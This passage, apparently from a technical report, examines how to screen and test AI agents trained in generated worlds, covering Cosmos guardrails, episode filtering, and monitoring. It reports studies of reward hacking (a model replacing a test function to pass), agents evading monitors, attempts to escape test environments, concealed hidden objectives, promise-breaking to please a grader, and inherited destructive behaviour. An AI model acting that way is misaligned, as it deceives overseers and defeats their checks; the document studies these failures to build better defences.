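If a generated world copies a game, training in it makes more copies, both in the computer's memory and in any recordings the developer keeps. In the United States, whether this copying is lawful would probably depend on fair use, an exception under which courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

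The developer can argue that nobody watches these frames for entertainment and that the finished agent produces key presses, which don't replace a Zelda game. The owner can answer that the developer avoided paying for a license. Copyright Alliance (2026), a brief from a rightsholders' group in a case about text models, argues that robust licensing markets for AI training exist and that courts should consider harm to them.

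There is some evidence of a market for licenses to train agents in games, since the SIMA Team trained its agent in seven commercial games under license. A generator that closely imitates those games could make further licenses unnecessary. But AI developers can cite Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, two 2025 cases in which federal judges in California accepted fair use defenses for training on books and rejected lost training licenses as a kind of market harm. The Copyright Alliance says relying on those decisions is misplaced, partly because a 2023 Supreme Court ruling took a narrower view of when a new use counts as transformative.

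A case about a legal research tool may be more relevant to agents trained in generated worlds than the cases about chatbots are. The tool's maker had trained it on material from the legal database Westlaw, and a court ruled against the company in 2025 even though the tool did not show that material to its users. Law360's *6 Copyright Cases To Watch In The Second Half Of 2026* (2026) listed the appeal as pending. However, the tool competed directly with Westlaw, whereas an agent that learned to walk in a world resembling Nintendo's Zelda games doesn't compete with Nintendo.

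### The lawsuits in late 2026

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which generates images and video, in a federal court in California. The two sides are still exchanging evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that a September 29 order requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. According to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, the court also ordered the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests.

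Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case by citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limits when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. This dispute would matter for a company that rents its generator to others, but it matters less for one that trains its own agent in its own generator, because there is no customer to blame.

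The consolidated cases against OpenAI in New York concern text, but a ruling could affect everyone who trains AI on copyrighted work. Motions to decide the cases without a trial were pending in late October. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that Midjourney and Runway, which makes video generators, asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use. Law professors and some AI startups sided with the authors and publishers.

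None of these lawsuits is about an interactive world. Disney's letter to Google comes closer, since Google makes one of the best-known generators of such worlds, but the letter is not a court ruling.

The Midjourney order implies that a court could require developers who keep provenance records to hand over recordings of their training worlds, which might prove copying that nobody had noticed. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to recommend keeping fewer records. But destroying records once a lawsuit is likely can bring penalties, and a developer without records can't show that its worlds were free of copied characters.

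### How NVIDIA's Cosmos filters prompts and video

Cosmos is a family of world models for training robots and driverless cars. Its guardrails are a useful example because *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes them in detail. Together with the prompt rewriting described in NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, a page that covers safety for the whole family, they work in this order:

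1. A program reduces each word of the prompt to its dictionary form and compares it with a blocklist. One match rejects the whole prompt.
2. Aegis, a language model fine-tuned for safety, sorts the prompt into categories. It blocks 11 of them, including violence, weapons, threats, suicide and sexual content. NVIDIA chose the stricter of two versions.
3. Another model expands the prompt with more detail and steers it away from objectionable meanings. According to NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail*, the first two checks also apply to the expanded text.
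4. Once the video exists, an image network summarizes each frame as a list of numbers, and a small classifier labels it safe or unsafe. One unsafe frame rejects the whole video.
5. A face detector finds faces, and the system pixelates any that cover more than 20 by 20 pixels.

The detail added in the third step may itself introduce unsafe content, and NVIDIA tests for this separately. By the time of the paper, its testers had examined more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos, rating each for several kinds of harm on a scale from 1 to 5 and marking the frames where the harm began and ended. The paper's account of this testing doesn't include the number of unsafe videos that got past the filters. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail* warns that the model may not moderate prompts accurately.

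*SafeWatch* (2024), which presents a competing filter, criticizes systems that judge a video frame by frame as slow, and as inaccurate because they don't analyze the video as a whole. A robot holding a knife looks the same in a single frame whether it is about to slice bread or has just turned toward a person. The classifier in Cosmos is small, so it should be fairly fast, but the criticism about accuracy applies to it too.

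NVIDIA states that developers cannot disable the guardrail in the first version's generation software. Its license also ends automatically if someone bypasses a safeguard. But anyone can download the models, and NVIDIA acknowledges that it can then see less of how people use them.

### Why these safeguards fit training poorly

NVIDIA says the hardest tests are those in which a harmless prompt produces an unsafe video, because there is no fixed method for them. Unsafe content in training usually arises this way, since a developer who asks for a million warehouses isn't trying to break the filter. Human users can stop and flag what they see, as in Project Genie, but an agent carries on and learns from whatever is rewarded.

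A filter for viewers also judges a scene by how it looks, but the scene's effect on an agent depends on what the agent did and what reward it received. In the warehouse, a judgment based on looks can be the opposite of one based on the agent's actions and rewards.

| What happens | Likely result of a filter for viewers | Likely effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| An injured worker lies bleeding, and the robot earns its reward by stopping | Blocked | Useful practice |
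| The robot shoves past calm-looking workers and earns full reward | Allowed | Learns to shove |
| An exit sign points to a blank wall | Allowed | Learns to distrust signs |
| The robot earns its reward for obeying a note on a box | Allowed | Learns to obey notes |

Developers want some of the scenes that these filters block. Parker-Holder and Fruchter present Genie 3's typed-in events partly as a way to create "what if" scenarios that teach agents to handle unexpected situations. For a robot that works near people, these would include accidents, fires and threats. A strict filter might block a prompt about a worker crushed by a forklift. The robot would then train in warehouses where nobody is ever hurt, and would not experience the situations in which stopping matters most. C4's word list similarly removed medical and legal pages along with the pornography.

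Pixelated faces could also become a proxy for nearby people. With a camera 1,280 pixels wide and a 90-degree view, a face 16 centimeters across covers 20 pixels at a distance of about five meters. In the training video, only people who face the robot from nearby would therefore have pixelated faces. A robot rewarded for slowing down near people might learn to slow down for pixelation, which is absent in a real warehouse. NVIDIA points out that blurring reduces bias by age, gender and ethnicity, but it also removes gaze and expression, which help people predict where someone is about to walk. A developer can test for the proxy by running the trained robot through the same scenes with and without the blur.

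Developers have more time to check generated content in training than in interactive use. At 24 frames a second, an interactive generator has about 42 milliseconds to produce and check each frame before a person sees it. In training, the agent may see a frame before it is checked, but it learns nothing from the episode until the next update. The developer can therefore take minutes to examine the whole episode, including the actions and the reward, before deciding whether to use it.

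A team can therefore protect people without filtering the agent's training data. It can blur faces and hide graphic scenes in the copies that reviewers watch, while the robot trains on the originals. If the generator won't produce a dangerous scene, the team can write the world as code or use a conventional simulator, where an engineer decides what happens when the robot hits a worker. With Cosmos, the team would need a custom license before switching off any built-in safeguards.

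## Screening episodes automatically before training

Developers can screen episodes automatically before the agent learns from them, excluding some from training and changing what others teach it. In a large run, this is the only review that most episodes will get.

### What to check and what to do about it

Screens can examine more or less of what happened, and each choice leaves something out.

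| What the screen examines | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The world, before the agent enters | A missing object, an impossible task | Anything that depends on what the agent does |
| Single frames | Gore, a copied character | Whether the robot pushed someone or stood nearby |
| The whole episode, with actions and reward | Shoving that earned full reward | Patterns across many harmless-looking episodes |
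| The set of episodes left after filtering | Kinds of task or world that have disappeared | Rare faults in single episodes |

Written rules take the fewest resources. A world written as code can record when the robot touches a person, so a rule can flag every episode in which that happened. A world model keeps no such record, so the developer needs either a classifier trained on labeled episodes or a general language or video model that answers questions such as "Did the robot push anyone?" A probe is a small classifier that reads the agent's internal activity instead of its behavior. It might detect cheating even when the behavior looks innocent, but it needs access to the agent's network and labeled examples of the cheating.

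When screening flags an episode, the developer can drop it, lower its reward, have a person review it or repair the world. Repair is the right response when the fault is in the world. If an exit sign points to a blank wall, dropping one episode leaves the sign in place for later episodes.

### A million episodes and 10,940 flags

Suppose 0.1% of a million episodes are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 950 of the 1,000 harmful episodes, misses 50 and raises 9,990 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

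$$\frac{950}{950+9{,}990}\approx 8.7\%$$

The classifier is good, but harmless episodes are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the harmful ones ten to one. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1%.

At two minutes per episode, one person would need about 365 hours, or nine weeks, to review all the flagged episodes, which is too long to hold up a training run. About 10 of every 11 flags would be false alarms, so reviewers could easily start dismissing warnings by habit, and reviewers at Anthropic did dismiss some correct ones.

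Passing flagged episodes to a slower and better screen could reduce the work. If this second screen had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 900 harmful episodes and 100 harmless ones would reach the reviewer, who could get through them in less than a week. Missed harmful episodes would rise from 50 to nearly 100. In practice, the mistakes won't be fully independent, because video models often misclassify the same scenes.

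The developer could also drop every flagged episode without review. This removes only 1.1% of the episodes and leaves 50 harmful ones among about 989,000. Human time is then better spent checking a random sample of flags, to find out what the screen gets wrong, and flags that point to a broken world.

The figure of 50 is hard to check. If about one in 20,000 unflagged episodes is harmful, a reviewer would have to watch some 60,000 to be fairly sure of seeing any. It is more efficient to plant known harmful episodes and count how many the screen catches. If it catches 190 of 200, its true catch rate is probably between 91% and 97%, provided the planted episodes resemble the real ones.

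These numbers change during training. If the robot learns that shoving saves time and does it in 10% of episodes, the same classifier flags 104,000 of a million episodes instead of 10,940, and about 91% of the flags are correct. It also misses 5,000 episodes that contain shoving. A sudden rise in flags is therefore a reason to stop the run and investigate, even if the screen is removing most of the bad episodes.

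### How dropping differs from penalizing

Penalizing an episode teaches the agent to avoid what it did, whereas dropping the episode teaches it nothing. The difference is clearest under the learning rule from Agent World Model, which makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

Suppose a robot makes 16 attempts at a delivery through a crowded aisle. In ten of them, it shoves past people, arrives and earns a reward of 1. In the other six, it waits, runs out of time and earns 0. The automatic screen catches nine of the ten attempts that involve shoving.

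| What happens to the nine caught shoves | Push on the missed shove | Push on each caught shove | Push on each patient attempt | Total push toward shoving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +7.7 |
| Dropped | +2.45 | none | −0.41 | +2.4 |
| Reward lowered to 0 | +3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 | +1.5 |
| Reward lowered to −1 | +2.45 | −0.82 | +0.82 | −4.9 |

The totals are only a rough guide to what the network learns, but they show that dropping the nine caught shoves makes the missed one more influential, because it is then the only success in the group. Removing the reward for caught shoves isn't enough either, because they then score the same as waiting, and the missed one still scores more. The group as a whole discourages shoving only when a caught shove scores worse than an honest failure. If the screen caught and dropped all ten, only six identical failures would remain.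 The robot would learn nothing from the group, so if it already shoved, it would go on shoving.

False alarms do more harm when the screen penalizes episodes than when it drops them. Wrongly dropping a careful delivery loses the developer one useful episode, while wrongly penalizing it teaches the robot to avoid careful deliveries. When only 9% of flags are right, the penalty applies to about ten innocent episodes for every harmful one. The wrongly penalized episodes are still only 1% of all innocent episodes, so the damage may be small if the mistakes are scattered. It could be serious if they cluster, for example in every world with crutches or wheelchairs.

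### A coding task with a loophole

In an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, researchers directly compared dropping episodes with penalizing them. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on 992 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would check its answer, but not that it could replace this function with its own. An answer that replaced the function could pass without solving the problem.

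Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. Without screening, it found the loophole in every run within about 80 to 100 updates, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems. The researchers repeated the training with five monitors. For each monitor, they dropped the flagged answers in three runs and penalized them in three others. One monitor was perfect because it ran the real tests. Two were copies of it with verdicts flipped to lower their accuracy to 90% and 70%. The other two were a probe and a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

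With the perfect monitor, penalties kept cheating at about 0% and dropping flagged answers kept it at 0.9%. Both groups of models also solved more problems honestly than models trained with no loophole, which surprised the researchers. Some cheating remained with dropping even though no successful cheat contributed to an update, probably because the monitor flagged only answers that failed the real tests. A correct answer that also replaced the test function kept its reward, so the habit of replacing the function grew. In the warehouse, a screen that flags only collisions would likewise leave near misses in the training data.

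With imperfect monitors, cheating stayed low in most runs and became dominant in a few, with little in between. It exceeded 20% in four of the 15 runs that dropped flagged episodes and in one of the 15 that penalized them.

The judge was the weakest monitor. Its accuracy was 67% on answers collected beforehand but only about 50% during training. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating, so most of its errors were false alarms. Penalizing the episodes it flagged kept cheating down, but two of three runs failed when those episodes were dropped instead. Penalties based on the probe held cheating at 0%, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. With penalties based on the 90% accurate monitor, cheating averaged 15% because one run failed. The probe may have been reacting to early signs of cheating, or the other monitor's failed run may have been bad luck, but three runs per setting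 are too few to tell.

Accuracy had a clearer effect on how well the models learned to program. The correlation between a monitor's accuracy and the final honest score was 0.83 with dropping and 0.75 with penalties. At the same accuracy, dropping left the score about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did. A developer therefore has to weigh a somewhat more capable agent against a higher risk that the bad behavior takes over.

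The failed runs show how it takes over. In one run with dropping, the monitor removed more than half of the answers, so the few cheats it missed made up most of the successes in each update. In the failed run with penalties, the penalty was too small. A passing answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and a caught cheat lost 3 points. With one cheat in ten slipping through, cheating earned on average

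$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 3.5=0.8$$

while an honest wrong answer earned 0.5. If the monitor catches a share *c* of cheats, the penalty *P* has to satisfy

$$P>\frac{r_{\text{cheat}}-r_{\text{fail}}}{c}$$

where *r* is the reward before any penalty. Here the threshold is 3/0.9, or about 3.3 points. The researchers suggest 4, but a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor is wrong.

The experiment covers one small model, one loophole and one kind of task. The successful answers were text that a monitor could read in full, which is easier than judging video from a generated warehouse.

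### Filters for robot videos

Published filters for generated robot data mostly check whether a video looks right. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), a generator of driving videos, uses a vision-language model to discard clips with errors such as vanishing objects or distorted shapes. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), which presents a robot model, describes using Gemini to judge each generated video from 16 frames for whether it followed the instruction and from 8 for whether the robot's movement was plausible. Gemini could easily miss a brief collision that fell between those frames.

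*Ego2Robot* (2026), which turns footage of human hands into robot data, starts with checks that take little compute. Rules reject frames in which the robot is not visible or collides with itself, and statistical checks flag abrupt or extreme movements. A vision-language model then compares the video with the task description.

Training data that includes actions can look right and still contain the wrong ones. In *RoboCurate*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) worked with generated videos to which another network had added the robot's presumed movements. In a hand-labeled set of 400, they found 27 good videos with movements that didn't match. A filter that judged plausibility from the video discarded one of the 27. Their own method replayed the movements in a conventional simulator, compared the result with the video and discarded 19. With so few cases, its true catch rate could be from about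 50% to 85%.

Robots trained with unfiltered data succeeded at 22.7% of simulated tabletop tasks. Two existing plausibility filters barely changed this rate, to 22.8% and 23.0%, while the full RoboCurate filter raised it to 29.3%. RoboCurate needs a simulator of the robot but not of the whole scene, so it could work for an invented warehouse. It would check whether the robot moved as commanded, but not whether the people around it reacted realistically.

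Video judges are also weak at physics. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 of them with human ratings of 800 generated videos of robots or hands manipulating objects. GPT-5.5's scores for physical realism correlated with the human ratings at 0.49, and no specialized video judge exceeded 0.42. GPT-5.5 overlooked extra hands, and another judge gave credit for a refrigerator door that never opened. Ma and colleagues then trained a small judge on 12,000 videos with scores checked by people. Its correlation on physical realism was 0.645, and on physical realism and instruction following together it scored 0.719, compared with 0.630 for the best commercial model. Human labels can thus improve a screen considerably, although the labeled videos in this study were of the same kinds as the test videos.

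### Filters for tool-use episodes

Logs of tool use are easier to screen because they are text, but a judge may still lack the evidence it needs. In *VideoResearchAgent* (2026), a language model decides which recorded episodes are good enough to train an agent that answers questions about videos. The judge receives the correct answer and the agent's messages, with placeholders instead of the images. If the agent misreads a frame and still gets the right answer, the judge can't detect the error.

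*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) generates dangerous tool-use episodes to train a safety monitor. One language model acts as the agent, another invents the tools' replies, and a third checks that the episode is complete, fits the task and contains the intended risk. If the episode fails, the system tries again, up to a limit, and can send the checker's comments back to the models that wrote the scenario.

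The resulting monitor predicts what is likely to happen next in an unfinished episode and stops the agent if the prediction looks unsafe. Averaged over four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behavior succeeded 7.1% of the time with the monitor and 39.7% without it. Xiong and colleagues built it for deployed agents. In training, stopping episodes early would save computing time but also prevent the agent from experiencing what happens after a mistake.

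Most of these pipelines prepare recordings for an agent to imitate. The filters' results may not carry over to agents that learn from rewards, because those agents keep changing their behavior in response to the filters.

### Anthropic's classifier for higher-risk training

After its security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its tests of unreleased models. The classifier detects attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment, and unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

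For higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, Anthropic deployed a similar classifier, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some environments remained closed pending human review and others pending an updated classifier.

The modification matters because a screen can train an agent to avoid detection. In the warehouse example, a penalty of −1 gives the undetected shove a training signal of +2.45 and each detected shove a signal of −0.82. If only the undetected shove happened behind a shelf, the robot learns to shove behind shelves. Blocking the action and recording a reward of 0 has a similar effect, because 0 is below the average reward whenever other attempts succeed.

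Dropping flagged episodes reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, since an undetected shove still earns +2.45. A developer who wants to remove it has to keep the classifier's flags from affecting which attempts the agent learns from. For example, when an episode is flagged, a person could repair the world and discard every episode from it, including the unflagged ones. This is slower, and undetected shoves in other worlds would still be rewarded.

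The coding experiment contains a possible example of evasion. In the runs where cheating took over, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, but it changed little in the others. In one run with the language model judge, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. The researchers consider this suggestive but had too few such runs to be sure.

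### What filtering does to the remaining data

A filter that removes few episodes overall can still remove most episodes of one kind. Suppose 1% of the loading bays have no lamp, and a judge wrongly rejects 80% of the deliveries there because the lamp is missing, but only 1% of the others. The filter removes only 1.8% of all episodes, but the share of unlit bays falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the robot could have learned from those bays not to follow lamps. C4's word list similarly removed a disproportionate share of text in some dialects. A team can detect this by comparing the features of the worlds before and after filtering.

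Regenerating an episode until it passes review can make matters worse by concentrating faults in the difficult scenarios. Suppose a generator gets a difficult scenario right in 10% of its attempts, and the reviewer catches nine out of ten faulty episodes. Of 100 attempts, 10 are good, 81 are faulty and rejected, and 9 are faulty but pass, so nearly half of the accepted episodes are faulty. For an easy scenario that the generator gets right 90% of the time, only about 1% of the accepted episodes would be faulty. The faults that remain are all of a kind that the reviewer can't detect. A developer should therefore record the number of attempts and distrust scenarios that needed many.

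A judge from the same model family as the generator may share its blind spots, which is plausible but hasn't been tested directly. Two judges can also share blind spots. Suppose a developer drops an episode if either of two judges flags it, and each judge misses 50 of 1,000 harmful episodes. If their mistakes are independent, only about two or three harmful episodes get past both, but if they have the same blind spots, all 50 do. Running both judges on the same planted cases would show how much their mistakes overlap.

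### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Even a filter that finds every harmful action may not remove a tendency of the model that generated the data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as the cat, and then have it continue lists of numbers. A filter keeps only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. A student model trains on these answers without seeing the instruction. When later asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

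The student normally has to start from the same base model as the teacher. A common explanation is that learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's network toward the teacher's, and in two networks with the same starting point, the same change can affect both numbers and animals. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found weak transfer between different base models.

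The effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing, and that it occurred only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked in just one of four models. Feng and colleagues also found almost no effect when they trained the whole network on 25,800 examples, with the student naming cats 3% of the time, against 87% for the smallest add-on. But with 500,000 examples, training the whole network passed on the preference strongly too. Repeating a small set many times didn't have the same effect as adding new examples, which is a problem for generated data because its main attraction is that a developer can always make more.

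*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that process images as well as text. These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as a fondness for cats, which are very different from a tendency to harm people.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion. They discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "clean", or named a destructive tool. Student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks on average, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The three training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so the average is uncertain.

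Some of the increase came from learning to act immediately in the teacher's terse style. To measure this, Dang and colleagues trained another student on plans from a teacher with the same style but a preference for reversible actions. In a version of the test where students could investigate before acting, 24.9% of the affected students' first actions were destructive, compared with 4.9% for this comparison student and 3.2% for the original model. An additional check by a language model removed only one of 1,200 plans and didn't reduce the effect. Nothing visible in the remaining plans explained the effect, since their actions were on average milder than those in the comparison plans.

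The filter may have contributed to the effect. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the run, and in one run it left plans for only 22 of the 60 tasks. The set of remaining tasks could carry information about the teacher that nobody would find by reading one plan at a time. The filter can't fully explain the effect, because the effect persisted in larger models where the filter kept most plans.

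Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 tool-use episodes with harmful steps, such as slowing down another program without permission. A Llama model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of test episodes before training on them and 24.9% after. When Gemini removed the harmful steps before training, the rate was 24.6%. The rate was 15.5% when Gemini wrote harmless episodes from the start, and 11.0% with harmless episodes from Claude.

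Generating harmless episodes worked better than cleaning up harmful ones, but even the harmless episodes raised the rate of leaking. Gemini and Llama have different base models, so this probably isn't subliminal learning in the narrow sense. The episodes may have carried visible traces in their structure or in gaps where steps had been removed. Gemini both wrote and cleaned the episodes, and another model might have removed more. The leaking test used a single prompt, and other tests for scheming found no change.

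In all these cases the student imitated the teacher's output. An agent trained by reinforcement learning in a generated world learns from its own actions, and nobody has tested whether a generator's traits can reach it through what it sees. The selection of episodes would be a more direct route. Feng and colleagues also studied a method in which a model told to love owls writes nothing and only helps choose, from existing pairs of better and worse answers, the pairs that best fit this preference. A student trained on the chosen pairs can acquire the preference. An ordinary screening model has no such instruction, but an unnoticed bias in it could still affect which of the agent's actions are kept for training. SIMA 2 learned from attempts scored by another Gemini model, so the agent and its judge may well have shared a base model. A judge from another model family should lower this risk,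 but Dixit's result, with Gemini as the source and Llama as the student, is a reason not to rely on that.

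## Testing the trained agent for what review missed

An agent can pick up a trait from episodes in which neither human nor automated review finds anything wrong, so developers also have to test the agent itself. These tests work even if nobody kept a record of the training worlds. They can confirm or rule out a goal the tester already has in mind, but they are much less useful for working out which goals to test for.

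### Four versions of one warehouse

Suppose a tester suspects the warehouse robot follows lamps. The tester makes four versions of one warehouse, with the loading bay and the lamp each present or absent, and gives the robot the same box and instruction in each.

| Version | A robot that seeks the bay | A robot that seeks lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Bay with a lamp | Delivers | Delivers |
| Bay, no lamp | Delivers | Wanders or stops |
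| Lamp, no bay | Searches and keeps the box | Takes the box to the lamp |
| Neither | Searches and keeps the box | Wanders or stops |

A failure at the unlit bay may only mean that the robot got lost in dimmer light. If it also carries the box straight to a lamp with no bay under it, it still has its skills but is using them for the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same reasoning when they scored their mice on the proxy goal, which had played no part in training.

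The empty version, with neither a lamp nor a bay, helps designers avoid blaming the wrong proxy. If the robot still puts the box down in the same corner, it has probably learned to go to that spot, and the lamp may be irrelevant. Similarly, the CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level wherever the coin was.

The lamp-only version is a little unfair, since a lamp is reasonable evidence that a bay is nearby. It would help to add a warehouse with the bay in plain view and the lamp at the far end of the building, so that the robot has to choose between them. If the robot goes to the bay there but takes longer to find bays without lamps, it is using lamps as a landmark.

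*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows why the versions without the proxy matter. In this 2026 paper, a language-model agent moved through small grids where it sometimes needed a key to open a door. The agent always succeeded. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of its runs. If the agent collects a key just by entering its square, it may have crossed that square anyway in some of those runs, and only running it in the same grids without the key can show how many.

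One warehouse is too few, because agents and world models both behave somewhat randomly. Suppose the tester runs 100 warehouses with and without the lamp. The robot succeeds both ways in 60 warehouses, only with the lamp in 32, only without it in 3, and neither way in 5. The 35 warehouses where the result changed are the informative ones, and chance would almost never split them 32 to 3. A split of 6 to 1 would be inconclusive, since chance produces one at least that uneven about one time in eight. Running all four versions of 100 warehouses takes 400 episodes, which would cost about $2,400 at Genie 4's public price if each lasted one minute.

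### Editing the lamp and nothing else

In a world written as code, the tester removes the lamp by deleting the line that creates it. If the lamp also lights the bay, the bay gets darker, so even here someone has to look at the result.

World models are harder to edit. The tester can change the prompt or edit the lamp out of the starting image, but the model may draw it again when the robot turns away and back. The model may also change things that usually appeared with lamps in its training footage, such as the people working under them. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), which presents a video model for robots, acknowledges that its model, like existing generative models, learns correlations between objects' interactions rather than their causes.

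Researchers are working on more precise editing. In *FORCE*, Sood and Lee (2026) built a world model that stores the interaction between each pair of objects separately, so a user can remove or change one interaction and the edit persists as the video continues. The precision of an edit depends on how precisely the model can locate objects in the video, and Sood and Lee conclude that current methods are not quite precise enough for editing.

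Until that improves, testers should include a control edit. Besides removing the lamp, the tester separately removes something that should make no difference, such as a fire extinguisher of about the same size. If the robot fails as often without the extinguisher as without the lamp, the editing itself is disturbing it. The tester should also run some unedited worlds twice to see how much the results vary by chance.

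Some evidence suggests that tests in generated video are informative. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested robot controllers inside a video model, with a vision-language model judging success. The tests ranked the controllers correctly relative to one another, although the video model had trouble producing realistic contact between objects. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), also finds such tests useful for ranking controllers, but notes that predicted and real success rates don't always match. The four-version test also relies on comparisons, but these results apply to it only partly because it compares different worlds for one robot rather than different robots in one world.

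The test can also give the wrong result if the judge only recognizes bays with a lamp over them, because the robot will appear to depend on lamps when it doesn't. With a few hundred episodes, a person can check where the box ended up in each one.

### Someone has to suspect the lamp

A tester is unlikely to run the four-version test on lamps without a reason to suspect them. The best place to find one is the training record, where comparing each feature with the reward would rank the lamp high among the features to test. Without a record, the tester has to rely on odd behavior in ordinary tests, guesses about the generator, or brute-force testing of many features.

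A brute-force test removes every object in turn. With 200 objects in each of 100 warehouses, that takes 20,000 episodes, which cost little to run in worlds written as code but would cost about $121,000 at Genie 4's public price. The test would find a proxy such as lamps, but it would miss one that isn't an object, such as the brightest part of the floor, or one that depends on two features together.

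It also can't find a proxy that lies outside the world. An agent may have learned to seek the judge's approval, and as long as the judge rewards correct deliveries, that agent will behave as intended however the lamps and bays are arranged. Adding more varied worlds doesn't help, for the same reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

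Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. They didn't simply state this in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or recognized a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

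A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents probably made honesty more prominent, which would lower all four figures, so the gap between the two conditions is more informative than any single figure. That gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is good evidence that the model came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader during this run. The method requires a model that can learn such beliefs from text, so it might work for a language-model agent like SIMA 2 but not for a small network that only steers a robot.

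### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran the best-known experiment on how much it helps a tester to see the training data. The experiment was a game, described by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The organizers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just 47 habits. The organizers also trained it to conceal this objective.

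Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network and training data | Used an interpretability tool to inspect the model's activity on a sentence about "concerning behaviors" | Succeeded in 1.5 researcher-hours |
| 2 | Network and training data | Catalogued odd behavior, then used the same kind of tool and wrote the openings of answers for the model to continue | Succeeded in 31 researcher-hours |
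| 3 | Network and training data, but not the interpretability tool | Wrote openings for the model to continue, then searched the data for terms that came up | Succeeded in 10 researcher-hours |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Questioned the model | Failed after more than 70 researcher-hours |

The tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits a network's internal activity into parts, and people interpret each part by reading the training text that activates it most. All three successful teams solved the game by finding the invented documents, which made up about one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the largest collection they received. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the model's trained quirks and never found their cause.

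Team 4 lacked both the data and the network, so its failure alone doesn't show which of them mattered. Comparing it with Team 3, which had the data but in practice never looked inside the network either, suggests that the data mattered. But the teams differed in size and background, Team 4 consisted of people from outside Anthropic, and there was only one team of each kind. The task was also possible without the data, because the model gave a detailed account of the 52 errors when asked directly about the fictional Oxford study behind them.

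The game probably makes searching training data look more effective than it is, because documents in the data stated the secret outright. No record of generated warehouses will contain a sentence about robots following lamps. In a later analysis, Marks and colleagues found that a simple search for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence ranked one of the invented documents 20th. Keyword searches usually failed unless the searcher already knew roughly what to look for.

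Another benefit of having the training data applies better to generated worlds. Team 4 could not rule out that someone had trained each quirk into the model directly. The other teams could see that the data contained no examples of some quirks, which left far fewer explanations to consider. A record of training worlds would let a tester rule out explanations in the same way, for example by checking whether the robot had ever earned a reward for stopping under a lamp.

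### Cheating that outlasts training

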